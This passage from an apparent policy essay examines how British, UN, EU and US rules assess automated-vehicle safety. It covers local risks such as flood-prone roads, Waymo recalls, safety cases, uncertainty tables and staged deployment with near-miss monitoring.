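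A twentyfold increase is surely disproportionate, but the residents of flood-prone roads may not count as a "group of road users". The draft mentions pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, none of which is defined by where people live. A regulator who wants principle 6 to cover dangerous places will probably have to say so explicitly.

Under principle 9, vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for, and need a strategy for when they might exceed those limits. This has the same effect as the exclusion rule if the designers have ruled out flood-prone roads. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely on principle 4, which covers adapting to road and weather conditions.

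Under Principle 10, the data on human drivers should come from similar locations and circumstances, so that a company can't compare its system's record in quiet suburbs with the national average for human drivers. The data should also represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which raises the standard considerably. If such drivers caused 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1, the invented system would fail on its average of 0.398 but still pass on ordinary roads, where its rate is 0.2.

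The Secretary of State must "have particular regard" to the principles, which is weaker than a duty to refuse every vehicle that falls short on one of them. The effect of the principles will depend heavily on how the minister uses that discretion.

In September, industry body ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called the draft a strong and sensible foundation. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) devoted a chapter to criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. The criteria include accessibility and dealings with the emergency services as well as road danger, so they cover some harms that crash rates miss.

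### Why the government declined a numerical target

During earlier research for the principles, people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport gave several reasons for leaving one out of the draft:

- Early British services will be too small, and cover too little territory, to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
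- Safety varies between types of road, which makes a fair benchmark hard to set, and a target that is too demanding would delay the benefits.
- Official statistics may not include the full range of collisions, and problems at some police forces have made the records for some regions unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

Police underreporting has little effect on national trends but could badly distort a local comparison. Suppose the police in one city record 7 of every 10 injury collisions, while a robotaxi company reports all of its own. If the robotaxis have 20% fewer injury collisions per mile than human drivers, they will appear to have 14% more. The same cars would look safer in a city where the police record a larger share of collisions.

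This is a good argument against making approval depend on a target for deaths or collisions. But it also makes principle 10 harder to apply, because comparing a system with drivers in similar locations requires the same local records that the department considers unreliable. Better police data, or cameras that record how human drivers behave at particular places, would help with both.

The draft relies on behaviour instead. The Department for Transport reasons that if a vehicle drives as careful and competent people do, the whole fleet will be as safe as those people. This reasoning is plausible for common situations, which examiners can observe, but less reliable for rare ones, because a car can drive impeccably throughout an assessment that never includes a flooded road.

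Regulators can also set numerical standards for behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original text, requires a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. An inspector can check such a rule on a test track in an afternoon, without collision statistics. British regulators could set similar limits for standing water or closed lanes without adopting an overall target.

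### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards voted for rules on automated driving. The rules are in two documents with different legal effects, so reports that the forum had "adopted" them are only partly right. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a global technical regulation, a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

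The June vote established the template, but the binding document, Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force immediately, around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected date of entry into force as about a month after the vote.

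Both documents require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer demonstrates this with a safety case, which UL 4600 also calls for. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single pass mark. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles on the road and report serious events. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single test method is enough, so the evidence has to combine simulation, controlled tests and real driving.

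For the invented system, one claim might be that the car never drives into water too deep to cross. The argument might be that its sensors detect the water and its software stops the car in time, and the evidence would include track tests and records from real roads. A reviewer could ask whether the company had tested stopping at 40 mph as well as at 20. A question like that might have uncovered Waymo's flood defect before the recall.

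A safety case is better than an average for assessing concentrated risk, because reviewers can examine one hazard at a time. But they may not notice a hazard that the company left out. Authorities are supposed to check that the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and how well they do this will depend on their staff. In an earlier British call for evidence, some respondents complained that regulators would rely too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, according to a summary in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) series.

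"Competent and careful" has no agreed measure. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority takes it to mean somebody good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Proposed UN guidance treats the standard as a general concept, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Manufacturers could compare their systems with a model driver or with a list of good behaviours. They would have to explain their choice, but neither approach would be presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the standard by different measures, and one measure might reveal a local danger that the other missed. The forum may vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

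The EU's 2022 regulation has a similar ambiguity. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher "overall level of risk" than manual driving in comparable services and situations. "Overall" suggests an average, but "situations" suggests a separate comparison for each kind of road. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours, which is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at an average speed of 25 mph. The invented system, with a rate of 0.398, would just pass, even though its rate on flood-prone roads is 50 times the limit.

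### Approval beforehand and recall afterwards

The United States mostly acts after deployment. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the global template, but may decide that it can't adopt it. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. It is accepting comments on the topics, which may include work zones and emergency responders, until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Until there is a binding rule, recalls are the main federal tool, although states can impose their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

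Recalls have a clear advantage for people who face a concentrated risk, because a company cannot avoid one by showing that its product is safe on average. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because of how its cars behaved at flooded roads, regardless of how few people they had injured elsewhere. The incident that led to the recall involved an empty car, so a recall does not require someone to have died.

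The disadvantage is that the danger has to appear in public, and somebody has to notice it. The invented system causes a death on flood-prone roads about once every 500 million miles, nearly twice the distance Waymo's cars had covered in total by June 2026. A regulator who waited for deaths could wait years. Less serious incidents happen sooner but are easier to miss, especially where there are no cameras.

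Approval and recall work best together, because approval can catch the dangers that somebody thought to list and recall can deal with the rest. The British and UN systems both include plans to monitor vehicles after approval, and the British minister will have to report each year on how safely they drive. The United States has fewer other safeguards when a recall fails, as happened when the closed-lane incidents resumed after Waymo had updated its software.

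### What an evaluation report should contain

No rule described here requires a company to publish a complete account of local risks. The list below combines existing requirements, draft requirements and inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Item | Existing or draft requirement | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| List of environments, and who chose it | The EU's 2022 regulation requires test scenarios based on the system's design limits, and a record of the method for generating additional ones | Name the people who chose the list, and let outsiders add to it |
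| Miles and uncertainty in each environment | None identified | Give the highest risk that the data allow, not just the number of deaths |
| Worst local result | British draft principle 10 calls for comparison with human drivers in comparable locations | Publish the worst result next to the local human rate |
| Untested environments | ISO 34503 requires developers to check how much of the design domain their tests cover | Name the gaps publicly |
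| Conditions for expansion | None identified | Set them before the results are in |
| Conditions for suspension | British draft principle 9 calls for a strategy when a vehicle may exceed its limits; the UN rules require reports of serious events | State which events stop the service, where, and what has to happen before it resumes |

The environments need to be chosen carefully because a system can't fail the assessment on a road that isn't on the list. Of the 65 organisations that answered the British call for evidence, the Department for Transport classified nine as insurers and none as disability groups. A wheelchair user might have suggested situations that an insurer wouldn't think of. People also disagree about who counts as a victim. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the group Sentient Futures asked UN experts to count animals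 as road users, and that some of the experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

Uncertainty matters just as much. Suppose the invented system has driven 100 million miles. The most likely record is no deaths at all, with a probability of 67%. The company could truthfully advertise 100 million miles without a death, but a useful report would look more like this:

| Environment | Miles | Deaths | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Status |
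|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99 million | 0 | 3 | Continue provisionally |
| Flood-prone roads | 1 million | 0 | 300 | Restrict |
| Snow | 0 | – | No estimate | Untested; keep out |

The record doesn't yet prove that the system is safer than human drivers on ordinary roads either, because its death rate there could still be three times the human rate. But this is much stronger evidence than the record on flood-prone roads, where the death rate could be 300 times the human rate. For a language model, the rows would be languages or locales, and an untested language would appear as a blank row instead of being hidden in a combined score.

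### When local proof is out of reach

No company could meet such a standard if it required statistical proof of safety before the first trip. Deaths are so rare that this proof would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving in each environment, and a company can't drive those miles without permission to operate. But a regulator can give permission gradually and ask for evidence that accumulates faster than data on deaths.

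With staged expansion, the regulator limits how much harm could happen before more evidence arrives. A simple way to set the size of a stage is

miles allowed = expected deaths the regulator will tolerate ÷ highest plausible death rate per mile

Suppose the regulator will tolerate 0.05 expected deaths in a stage, which is about a 1-in-20 chance of a death. If tests and simulations suggest that the death rate on flood-prone roads is no higher than 20 per 100 million miles, the first stage can be 250,000 miles on those roads. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, 1% of them on flood-prone roads, would finish it in about three months. If the evidence then lowers the highest plausible rate to 5 per 100 million miles, the next stage can be a million miles. The regulator could reduce the danger further by requiring safety drivers at first.

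A stage of that size would probably include no deaths even if the system were dangerous, so the regulator has to look at near misses. If there are 100 near misses for every death, the invented system would have about five in the first stage, while a system as safe as human drivers would have about one every four stages. Two or more near misses would be a strong warning, because they would occur about 96% of the time with the dangerous system and about 3% of the time with the safer one.

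The weak point is that the ratio of near misses to deaths varies between environments, but there is some evidence that near-miss measures detect danger in general. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation that tested two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier about 88% of the time on distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time on time left before a collision.

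Those results don't show that a fleet with fewer near misses will have fewer deaths, and some hazards, such as floods, may kill without causing near misses first. Each known hazard therefore needs its own warning sign, such as how often a car fails to stop for standing water. On a closed track, 300 varied encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. This would be direct evidence about the behaviour that causes the deaths, though it wouldn't prove that the death rate is low.

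The regulator also has to know about near misses. Some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted the law to require companies to report them, partly because the cars might not detect every one, and some asked the government to define what counts as a near miss. Without a definition, a company could report fewer near misses by changing how it counts them.

Permission should remain provisional until the cars have driven enough miles to measure their death rate, which may never happen in a rare environment. A company could move to the next stage only if it had driven the miles allotted to its current stage, passed the tests for each known hazard and explained every serious incident. After a major software update, it should go back a stage until it has repeated the tests, because older evidence may no longer apply, as with the Waymo release that preceded the school bus violations in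 Austin.

Conditions for suspension are most useful when the company and the regulator agree on them in advance. If Waymo had returned to freeways in June 2026 on condition that it leave them after one more of its cars entered a closed lane, it would have left in early October. That would probably have prevented most of the eleven incidents that followed its return.

A limit of one incident may be too strict for less serious hazards. Suppose a well-repaired fleet still has one bad day every ten months on average. A rule that suspends service after any bad day would suspend it in about 10% of months, while a rule that requires two bad days in the same month would suspend it in about 0.5%. Counting days instead of cars avoids counting one shared error several times. For closed lanes with workers in them, the stricter rule still seems right, because the cars can usually take surface streets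 while engineers investigate.

The agreement also has to specify what ends a suspension. Cars kept off the freeway can't enter its closed lanes, so several months without an incident would be no evidence that the company had fixed the fault.
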